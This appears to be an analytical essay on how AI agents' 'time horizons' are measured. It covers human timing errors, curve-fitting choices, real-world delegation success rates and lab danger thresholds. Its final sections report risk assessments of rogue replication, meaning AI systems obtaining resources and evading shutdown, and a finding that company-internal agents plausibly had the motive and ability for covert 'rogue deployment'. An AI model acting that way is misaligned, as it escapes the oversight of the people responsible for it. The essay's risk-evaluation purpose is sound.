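Messiness can also distort the slope. If the one-hour tasks in a suite are mostly clean and the eight-hour tasks mostly messy, success will fall more steeply with length than it would for either kind of task alone. METR acknowledged in a March 2026 note that the types of task common at a given length have a lot of influence. Evaluators can avoid this distortion by including both clean and messy tasks at every length and fitting a separate curve to each kind.

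Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an essay by Nathan Witkin, criticizes people who share METR's graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Witkin's objections include the graph's reliance on clean tasks and weak human timings. METR agrees with much of the point about clean tasks. In its comparison of domains, it expects every benchmark to be easier than real tasks in the same domain, and says it doesn't know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of improvement. If the gap is a constant factor, real work would follow the same trend some months later, but if AI improves more slowly on real tasks, the benchmark trend would become less and less informative about jobs.

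### Automatic scoring and human review

Automatic tests make scoring easy, but they check only what their writer thought to test. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke conventions.

If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every length, no agent could succeed more than 50% of the time even on the shortest tasks, and its 50% horizon would disappear. This would judge agents too harshly against people, whose completion times also come from work that only had to pass a test. When METR's contractors fixed issues in METR's code, maintainers graded only two of four fixes as ready to use. A stricter standard therefore has to apply to both agents and people, and task lengths must include the time people need to make their work acceptable.

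Having experts review all the passing work is expensive, so an evaluator could have them review a random sample. If an agent passes the tests on 60% of four-hour tasks and reviewers accept 70% of the sampled passes, its estimated success rate after review is 42%. Reviewers shouldn't know whether a person or an agent did the work, and two of them should grade some of the same items to measure how often they agree.

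### Tasks that companies delegate to agents

Companies that use their own agents every day can measure success on real work. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents completed research tasks that its staff had delegated to them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
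|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks are about as realistic as possible, but nobody kept them the same from month to month. The Rundown AI points out that both stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could explain the improvement. Those choices could have a large effect because success rates vary so much between kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If a team delegated only serving code at first and later made monitoring 39% of its requests, its success rate would rise from 25% to 46% with no change in the agents.

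The scoring is also less certain than on a benchmark. For similar figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If these were 30% of all tasks, a measured success rate of 46% would be compatible with a true rate from 32% to 62%.

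Success rates also depend on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. According to OpenAI's September report, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the previous six months. If half of October's successes in this band needed help, agents completed 35% of the tasks alone and another 35% with help. Only the 35% completed alone is comparable with a METR horizon, though a manager might care about the combined 70%.

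Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimated this share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It also weights tasks by human working time, so one 20-hour task counts as much as twenty 1-hour tasks. This share and OpenAI's success rates could therefore move in opposite directions.

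### Naam's comparison with converted horizons

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons converted from Epoch's index with data from OpenAI and data Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. For the models the companies used, the converted 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

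The October success rates are roughly consistent with this. Placing each band at its logarithmic midpoint and drawing METR's success curve through the two points gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. So an agent that completes nearly half of its three-hour assignments alone may be 80% reliable only on very short ones.

Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's graph greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The essay discusses three objections.

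One possible explanation for the 33-fold gap is that Epoch's index is the wrong measure to convert. Errors in the conversion could shrink the gap but probably not close it. The conversion is weak for the newest models, but varying the rate across the plausible range of 4 to 6 index points per doubling changes the result by less than a factor of four. Closing the gap would require an error of five doublings, or about 25 points at the usual rate, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and the best model in December.

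Anthropic may also be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. That would affect the 133-fold comparison, which uses the best model from any company. It would matter little for the 33-fold comparison, because Naam matched those index scores to the models in use.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, but nobody removes them from an ordinary working day. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an idea work that can't. Even a small share of such requests has a huge effect at 80% success. The table shows an agent with a true 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6:

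| Share of tasks that nobody could complete | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7 hours 45 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6 hours 35 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 18% | 6 hours | 8 minutes |
| 20% | 5 hours 30 minutes | None |

If 18% of the tasks are impossible, the measured 80% horizon is about one-fourteenth of its true value, while the measured 50% horizon is more than half of its true value. A company could estimate the actual share of impossible tasks by having skilled people attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

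The two sets of human times may also assume different levels of familiarity with the code. METR's times are for people new to the code, who took more than an hour longer than maintainers on the four issues it compared. OpenAI doesn't say how well its imagined person knows the project. If its estimates are for its own researchers, who do know it, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might take a METR contractor about an hour and a half. That alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 4- and 5-fold. The difference would matter much less at 50% success, where the tasks are longer.

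Whether the gap is growing also depends on the success rate. Repeating the calculation with OpenAI's March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon had barely changed. If the slope was 0.6 in both months, however, the 80% horizon rose from 8 to 31 minutes. The two bands start at 2 hours, so they provide little evidence about 15-minute tasks, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October.

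Naam is right that agents do much worse on delegated research than converted horizons suggest. The factor of 33 is far less reliable because it depends on both an uncertain conversion and the success rate most sensitive to impossible tasks. Comparing 50% horizons, or success rates on two- to four-hour tasks, would be fairer.

### Costly tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 update shows a similar weakness in tests that METR designed itself. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents do worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper tasks of the same length. This is a problem for anyone building a suite on a limited budget, since they will tend to choose cheap tasks. METR noted in 2025 that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve a model's performance on them through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful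 attempts.

Suppose an agent completes 50% of the 20-hour tasks that are cheap to build and 25% of those that are expensive to build. A suite with nine cheap tasks for every expensive one would show a success rate of 47.5%, and a suite with equal numbers would show 37.5%. If the same difference held at other lengths, with a slope of 0.6, the first suite would give a horizon about 1.6 times as long as the second. An evaluator who can afford only a few expensive tasks can give them more weight, to match their share of the work of interest. This widens the confidence interval but keeps the horizon from depending on which tasks were cheap to build.

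Agents were also weaker at tasks that required judgment without fast feedback. In one of METR's tests, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new research direction.

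Reports from inside OpenAI are more mixed. Researchers there criticized agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent whose proposals are mostly poor can still be valuable if a person can quickly pick out the good ones.

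Judgment tasks should not go on the same curve as software tasks just because both have a human completion time. If an agent completes half of the 20-hour software tasks and none of the 20-hour design tasks, an average of 25% hides the most important result. The evaluator should report the two separately and state the number of judgment tasks, because even if reviewers reject all 20 designs in a test, the agent's true success rate could be as high as 14%. Partial grades would give more information than a pass mark that no design reaches, particularly if the same reviewers also grade designs by people and don't know who made each design.

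## How the unit changes the estimated trend

When an evaluator plots each model's horizon against its release date, the slope of the line gives the doubling time. Forecasts depend on this slope more than on any single horizon. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says the two most important numbers to estimate are the long-run slope and the date it implies for a one-month horizon. Some errors in the human times shift every horizon without changing the slope, while others change the slope.

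### Level and slope

Suppose the evaluator records a task with a true length of t as

m = c × t^k

The constant c represents an error that is proportionally the same at every length, as when everyone timed is twice as fast as intended. The exponent k represents an error that changes with length. It is 1 if there is no such error, and below 1 if the recorded lengths of long tasks are too short relative to those of short tasks.

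The recorded lengths have no influence on which tasks a model solves. A model with a true horizon of h succeeds half the time on tasks with a true length of h, and the evaluator has recorded those tasks as c × h^k. The reported horizon is therefore

H = c × h^k

Now let the true horizon start at h₀ and double every T months, so that after d months it is h₀ × 2^(d/T). With logarithms to base 2,

log H = log c + k log h₀ + (k/T) × d

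On a logarithmic axis this is a straight line. Changing c only moves the line up or down. The slope is k/T, so the reported doubling time is T/k.

The table shows two cases with a true doubling time of 7 months. In the last column, one-hour tasks are assigned the right length, but the evaluator timed stronger people on longer tasks, so k is 0.9.

| Months | True horizon | Every human time halved | Stronger people on longer tasks |
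|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| 14 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 21 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| 28 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours 8 minutes |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 7 months | 7.8 months |

If every human time is halved, the trend reaches any given length one doubling time later, or 7 months. A tenfold error in the human times would move the date by 3.3 doubling times. That is 23 months at the old rate, but only 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026. An error that scales every human time by the same factor therefore shifts a forecast by fewer months when progress is fast.

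It doesn't take much to produce a k of 0.9. The people timed on 16-hour tasks would only have to be 32% faster than those timed on one-hour tasks. The effect on the trend depends on how wide a range of lengths the trend covers. If people are E times as fast at the top of the range as at the bottom, and the longest tasks are R times as long as the shortest, then

k = 1 − log E / log R

If people are twice as fast at the top of the range, k is 0.92 over a 10,000-fold range, and a doubling time of 7 months becomes 7.6. Over a 16-fold range, k is 0.75 and the doubling time becomes 9.3 months. METR argues that an error related to task length wouldn't affect its doubling time much, because its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000. This argument is sound for the trend since 2019, but much weaker for a trend through the models of a single year, which cover a narrower range.

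Neither error can be detected from the models' results, only from more data on people. If k is 0.9, the fitted success curves are steeper, with a slope of β/k, but they fit just as well.

The same algebra converts a trend from one unit to another. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A horizon that doubles every 7 months in human time would then double every 7 to 10 months in tokens. Epoch's index has no doubling time because its zero is arbitrary. But an evaluator can convert its recent gain of 14 points a year into a doubling time for the horizon by assuming how many points correspond to one doubling. The result is 3.4 months at 4 points per doubling, 4.3 months at 5 points and 5.1 months at 6 points.

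It also helps in comparing benchmarks with real work. If horizons on real work were always a thirtieth of METR's, they would double just as quickly. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend. That would mean k is below 1 for real work, but four months of data is too little to estimate it.

### How far the human times can move the trend

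METR treats each task's human time as exactly known when it calculates a horizon. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler tested how much this assumption affects horizons and doubling times.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons | Effect on doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider | Less than 10% |
| Assume a consistent error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | Less than 10% |
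| Count failed attempts | 28–47% longer | Less than 10% |
| Correct for stronger people on harder tasks | Could not be tested | Could not be tested |

The first three results are what we would expect from the derivation. A consistent error changes c, and a factor of 2.3 moves forecast dates by about 8 months at the old doubling time and 4 months at the new one. Counting failures also mostly changes c. Even if the 28% applied to models with one-minute horizons and the 47% to models with 17-hour horizons, k would be 1.02, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 6.9 months.

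The untested bias acts on k, so the figure of 10% doesn't cover it. Between one-minute and 16-hour tasks, k falls to 0.9 if the people timed on the longest tasks are twice as fast as those timed on the shortest. The spread in METR's timings suggests that someone one standard deviation faster than typical is slightly more than twice as fast. Assigning the best people to the longest tasks could therefore change the doubling time by more than any variation ErnestScribbler tried. The true doubling time would be shorter than the reported one. To test this, ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data showing which attempts came from the same person.

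### Random errors in task lengths

Random errors don't fit the formula with c and k because they make some tasks look too long and others too short. They still affect the trend because they mostly raise the horizons of the newest models, which are the only ones that solve the overestimated tasks at the top of the suite.

To correct for this in its March 2026 note, METR added errors whose variance was λ times the variance already present, and fitted the formula

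horizon with added error = reported horizon × exp(bλ)

The reported horizon corresponds to λ = 0. Error-free lengths would correspond to λ = −1, so the corrected horizon is the reported one times exp(−b). Correcting Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes implies b = 0.45, so doubling the error variance would raise the horizon by 57% on average.

METR estimates in its summary that the reduction for the best models is about 30%, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. That uncertainty is serious for a short trend. For example, the best reported horizon might rise from 1 hour to 12 hours in a year, with only the last figure needing correction.

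| Reduction in the last horizon | Corrected horizon | Doubling time over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 hours | 3.3 months |
| 36% (METR's estimate for Opus 4.6) | 7 hours 38 minutes | 4.1 months |
| 60% | 4 hours 48 minutes | 5.3 months |

Reducing the last figure by 36% has little effect on a trend over seven years. If the horizon rose from 2 seconds to 12 hours in that time, the reduction would lengthen the doubling time from 5.8 to 6.1 months.

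Some recent 50% horizons stayed above 8 hours even when METR capped every task length at 8 hours. METR takes this as a sign that the long horizons aren't caused by a few wildly overestimated tasks. The cap can't detect smaller errors, such as a 2-hour task recorded as 6 hours.

### Curve choice and a mistake in the fit

Until 3 March 2026, METR's horizons contained an error unrelated to human times. When METR's software searched for the h and β that best fitted a model's results, it subtracted a penalty of β² from the score of each fit. Statisticians use this technique, called regularization, to stop a fit from following noise. The penalty favored small values of β and made every success curve slightly too shallow.

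A curve that is too shallow raises the estimated horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. Suppose one model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and another on 20%, and the fitted curves match both rates. If the base-2 slope drops from 0.6 to 0.5, the strong model's 50% horizon rises from 10 hours to almost 14, and the weak model's falls from 24 minutes to 18. The horizons are further apart, so progress between the two models looks faster than it was.

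Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. If the best horizon appeared to grow from 1 hour to 12 hours in a year, the estimated doubling time would be 3.3 months. If the 12-hour figure was 25% too high, the correct doubling time would be 3.7 months. METR's code still contains the penalty, but its weight is too small to have a practical effect.

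After finding the mistake, METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve. Some allowed for a model that occasionally fails a very easy task, for example by capping the chance of success at 99.5%. Others used a curve with a different shape or no fixed shape. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

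The choice matters less once the horizons are corrected for random errors in the task lengths. These are 50% horizons for Opus 4.6, with most of the uncorrected ones worked back from METR's percentages:

| Curve | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 11 hours 59 minutes | 7 hours 38 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 hours 20 minutes | 7 hours 51 minutes | 5 hours 36 minutes |
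| Success limited to 99.5% | About 11 hours | 7 hours 4 minutes | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| Weibull curve | About 11 hours | 6 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 13 minutes |

The shared-slope curve barely needs the correction, probably because random errors can't flatten one model's curve without flattening all of them. It also predicted results on new task families best. An evaluator whose best models are near the suite's upper limit should therefore report horizons from a shared slope, at least alongside the usual horizons.

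Changing the curve can also change the estimates for older models. With the spline that Nguyen and Fithian used, the estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals, while those for the strongest models hardly changed. A trend that begins with GPT-4-era models would therefore have a different slope under the two methods, because its starting point would differ but its endpoint would be about the same.

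### Intervals near the limit of the suite

A suite can locate a model's 50% horizon only if it contains tasks that the model solves and longer ones that it usually fails. METR's suite had few long tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 usually failed. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software tasks estimated to be over 8 hours long. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

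With so little data at the top, the horizon depends on extending a curve whose slope is uncertain. Suppose the results show clearly that a model succeeds on 70% of four-hour tasks:

| Slope (base 2) | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 hours 40 minutes |
| 0.6 | 10 hours 40 minutes |
| 0.3 | 28 hours |

An equally large error in the slope adds about 17 hours in one direction and removes 3 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is similarly lopsided, running from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. Its upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. METR calculates the interval by randomly resampling the tasks. Some of the resamples leave out most of the tasks that Opus 4.6 fails, so the curve stays above 50% until well past the length of the longest task.

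METR's intervals had been widening for some time. They used to extend about a factor of 2 in each direction, but for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the first suite, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the result for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

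The wide intervals make a trend look less certain than it is. If METR had happened to write unusually easy long tasks, the horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would both be too long, but the ratio between them would change less than either. METR notes that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller errors than individual horizons for this reason. But it calculates each model's interval from separate redraws of the tasks, so readers can't combine the published intervals to work out the error in a ratio or a doubling time. To estimate the error in a doubling time, an evaluator should redraw the tasks, fit all the models to the same redraw, calculate one doubling time, and repeat. A redraw that doubles every horizon then leaves the doubling time unchanged.

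This doesn't fix a trend whose last points lie beyond the range of task lengths in the suite. If the newest model solves nearly every task, redrawing the sample of tasks can raise its estimated horizon to 60 hours while an older model's stays at 5. Leaving the newest model out of the fit, or giving only a lower bound for its horizon, loses less information than it seems to.

### Steady or accelerating growth

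Acceleration can mean that growth sped up once and then continued at the new rate, or that it keeps speeding up. The evidence for a single speed-up is much better.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR enlarged its suite in early 2026, compares growth of about threefold a year before 2024 with tenfold a year since. These rates correspond to doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months. The essay expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing. The doubling time of 3.6 months in METR's November update shows no sign of this yet, although its confidence interval leaves room for a modest slowdown.

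Errors in human times could explain part of the speed-up. METR's January note includes a warning from Tom Cunningham, also at METR, that most of the longer tasks have no human timing, so a consistent error in the estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The error wouldn't have to be large. On METR's first suite, the best horizon rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. For a doubling time that stayed at 210 days to look like 135, the lengths of five-hour tasks would have to be too long by a factor of about 1.8 relative to those of one-hour tasks. Single estimates are often wrong by more than that, but most of the long tasks would have to be wrong in the same direction.

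But measures that don't use human times also began to rise faster. Epoch AI studied four measures, including its own index, and found a clear acceleration in several of them around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024. Errors in human times can't explain a faster rise in the index, because it doesn't use them. Epoch AI cautions that other work may not have sped up as much as programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check.

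Whether growth is still speeding up is a harder question. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes to the results from METR's enlarged suite, using item response theory. In one shape the horizon doubles at a steady rate. In a second, the quadratic, growth accelerates. A power law can do either, and a saturating curve eventually levels off. All four predicted left-out results about equally well, but their forecasts for 50% horizons differ by years:

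| Shape | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

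The steady curve has a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval: 3.7 to 5.1). The essay also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, but the data had no effect on that date, so the result repeated the initial assumption. The power law did not support slowing growth.

A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would rule out some of these shapes, and guessed that a steady trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. The essay then added the older models, but the four shapes still fitted about equally well. The older results put a visible bend in the trend that no single smooth curve follows closely, and the essay didn't try two straight lines joined at the bend. That would have been the most useful comparison, because a smooth accelerating curve can fit well just by rounding off one past speed-up, and it will then predict further speed-ups without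 evidence for them.

The case for continued acceleration rests partly on a theoretical argument that METR's January note accepts as good. An AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon. But the argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. In one forecasting model that METR mentions, built by the AI Futures Project, changing only the assumed acceleration can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

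The unit can also make the estimated growth faster. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a horizon measured relative to people's success rates. For the same models on the same tasks, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months, so the doubling time depends on the unit as well as the models.

An evaluator can reasonably report a recent doubling time as a description of the past. A forecast several doublings ahead should give dates for both steady and accelerating growth, because the choice between them matters more than any plausible error in the starting level. From a horizon of 12 hours, reaching 167 hours (a month of full-time work) takes 3.8 doublings, or 14 months at 3.6 months each. Starting from the corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes would add a little over 2 months, while returning to a doubling time of 7 months would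 add 13.

### Are 80% horizons ten times too long?

The essay on trajectories also claims that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long, because METR ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The argument depends on the difference between two meanings of an 80% horizon. It can mean the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks.

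Suppose a model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a two-hour task of average difficulty, and that its odds are 16 times better on an easy one and 16 times worse on a hard one. Its chances are then 98% on the easy task and 20% on the hard one. If the three kinds are equally common, it succeeds on 66% of two-hour tasks, because an easy task can raise an 80% chance by at most 20 points, while a hard one can lower it by up to 80. If each kind has a slope of 0.6, tasks would have to be less than a quarter as long for the model to succeed on 80% of randomly picked ones. At 50% the gains and losses cancel, so the horizon is the same whether it is defined by tasks of average difficulty or by randomly picked ones.

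For someone who wants to delegate work, the success rate that matters is the one on randomly picked tasks. The essay calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for randomly picked tasks. METR had published an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for the model.

METR's staff replied in the comments that its horizons already reflect randomly chosen tasks. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, and the variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower, which shortens the 80% horizon. METR doesn't estimate average difficulty separately, so it can't calculate the horizon for a task of average difficulty. The essay's author agreed that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but maintained that METR's figure doesn't exactly match either definition.

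The essay's figures for random tasks are much lower than METR's, at about 5 minutes for the best model in the data compared with 42. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the essay's figures were low because its model treated errors in estimated lengths as real differences in difficulty. If someone records a one-hour task as 10 minutes long, it looks like an exceptionally hard 10-minute task. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had human timings, so there were many such errors. The essay's author found this explanation plausible.

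METR's correction for random errors also contradicts the claim that its 80% horizons are ten times too long, since the correction raises them by around 20% (possibly anywhere from 0 to 50%). Variation in difficulty within the suite therefore doesn't cause a tenfold overestimate, though the horizons are uncertain and may well overstate what agents do on messier work.

The essay says that its correction would change forecasts by no more than about a year because it only shifts the level. This holds for its quadratic curve, where the correction moves the date of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 months. If the horizon instead doubles at a steady rate, the date moves by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. When the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, a level error must be about 25-fold, as it is here, to cause a delay that long.

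### Checks to publish with a trend

- The doubling time from at least two start dates, and again without the newest model.
- The doubling time from tasks with human timings only, next to the one from all tasks.
- An anonymous code for each person timed, so that others can test whether stronger people did the longer tasks.
- Horizons from a shared slope as well as from separate slopes, with the exact fitting method and any penalty.
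- A confidence interval for the doubling time that redraws the tasks for all models together and varies the task lengths within their known errors.
- The number of tasks longer than the best model's horizon, how many of them it fails, and how many have a human timing.
- For any forecast, the dates under both steady and accelerating growth.

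## Setting danger thresholds in a chosen unit

A trend in hours can be used to estimate when AI will reach a danger threshold only if the threshold is also in hours. Companies usually describe their thresholds in words, such as the ability to do the work of a research engineer. To convert such a threshold into hours, somebody has to choose the tasks, the people to compare with and the success rate that counts as a pass.

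### From a job description to a pass mark

Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent can do the work of its research engineers. It could draw 100 tasks from the engineers' last three months of work, give them to the agent, and have reviewers judge the results. Each unit helps with part of this test:

- Human time helps with drawing the sample. If every task has the same chance of selection, most may be ten-minute fixes, so the company may prefer to select tasks in proportion to the hours they took.
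- Skill tiers help to check that the sample includes work only an experienced engineer could do.
- Money limits what the agent may spend. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and the company accepts five times the human cost, the agent can spend up to $4,000 per completed eight-hour task.
- Latent difficulty shows which tasks are still out of reach and how far, but a score on that scale doesn't correspond to a job.

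Engineers sometimes fail too, so the pass mark should come from their success rate on such tasks. If that rate is 80%, an equally good agent could easily score anywhere from 72% to 88% on 100 tasks. Suppose the company's rule is to strengthen its safeguards unless it can show that the agent is worse than the engineers. It would then have to strengthen them if the agent succeeded on 73 tasks. The agent would need 87 successes if the company instead waited for proof that it is at least as good as the engineers.

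An average can also hide a missing skill. If 15% of the tasks involve choosing experiments, an agent that fails all of them but completes 95% of the rest scores 81%. It would pass, although it couldn't replace an engineer. The company can prevent this by setting a minimum score for each kind of work.

### The wording of the frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if AI capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI. Automated research must be a plausible cause of the speedup.

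Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Twice that rate would be an 81-fold gain in a year, not 18-fold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also mix kinds of worker with rates of progress. The table shows their 2025 versions.

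| Framework | Threshold for AI research | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Kind of worker, with a limit in money |
| | Double the rate of AI progress | Rate of progress |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Kind of worker |
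| | "Critical": a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Kind of worker, or rate of progress |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a comparable cost | Kind of worker, with a limit in money |
| | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Rate of progress |

None of these thresholds uses human completion time, and neither do the cyber thresholds in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions. OpenAI's thresholds depend on how well protected the targets are and how much of an operation the model can carry out without people. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model's help would add harm on a severe scale.

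Companies often revise their thresholds, so a quoted threshold needs a date. Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December 2026, but it was the fifth that year, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes. An earlier version had a separate threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research work. That is easier to test than a rate of progress, because the company can give a model a junior researcher's tasks. But a model could pass this threshold and still barely speed up research if the company is mainly short of computing power or good ideas.

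### METR's 20-hour ceiling

METR has compared time horizons directly with dangerous abilities. In its evaluation of GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from rogue replication, in which AI systems obtain their own resources and evade shutdown. METR repeated the assessment when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, and judged that a 50% time horizon of 20 hours would still be below the level needed for catastrophic risk by either route.

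For automated research, the level of concern was agents making researchers more than ten times faster. METR argued that this would require agents to do nearly all engineering with very little supervision, since checking and correcting an agent's code in detail probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. If checking takes 10% of that time, researchers can become at most ten times faster, even if the agent writes the code instantly. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would fail half of its 20-hour tasks, and METR expected its 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, so people would have to check a lot of its work. METR also expected agents to do worse in messy real settings than on its task suite.

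GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR combined high estimates of the model's horizon and of the growth rate to calculate a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. In March, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at almost 12 hours. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its task suite was unreliable above 16 hours.

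As models approached the 20-hour level, METR could no longer tell reliably whether they had passed it. There was an earlier hint of this in the Codex-Max report, where METR combined the best result from any agent on each task into one imaginary agent, to see how long a horizon the suite could certainly measure. The imaginary agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks METR considered faulty. A threshold in hours is only useful if the suite has plenty of tasks much longer than the threshold, and METR didn't publish tasks of up to 200 hours until November.

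Meanwhile, METR had begun to assess risk with much better access to the companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and how the companies used and monitored them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. A time horizon alone would not have been enough to reach this conclusion, which also depends on motive and monitoring.

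### OpenAI's research intern

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that in a 2025 livestream, OpenAI set goals of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

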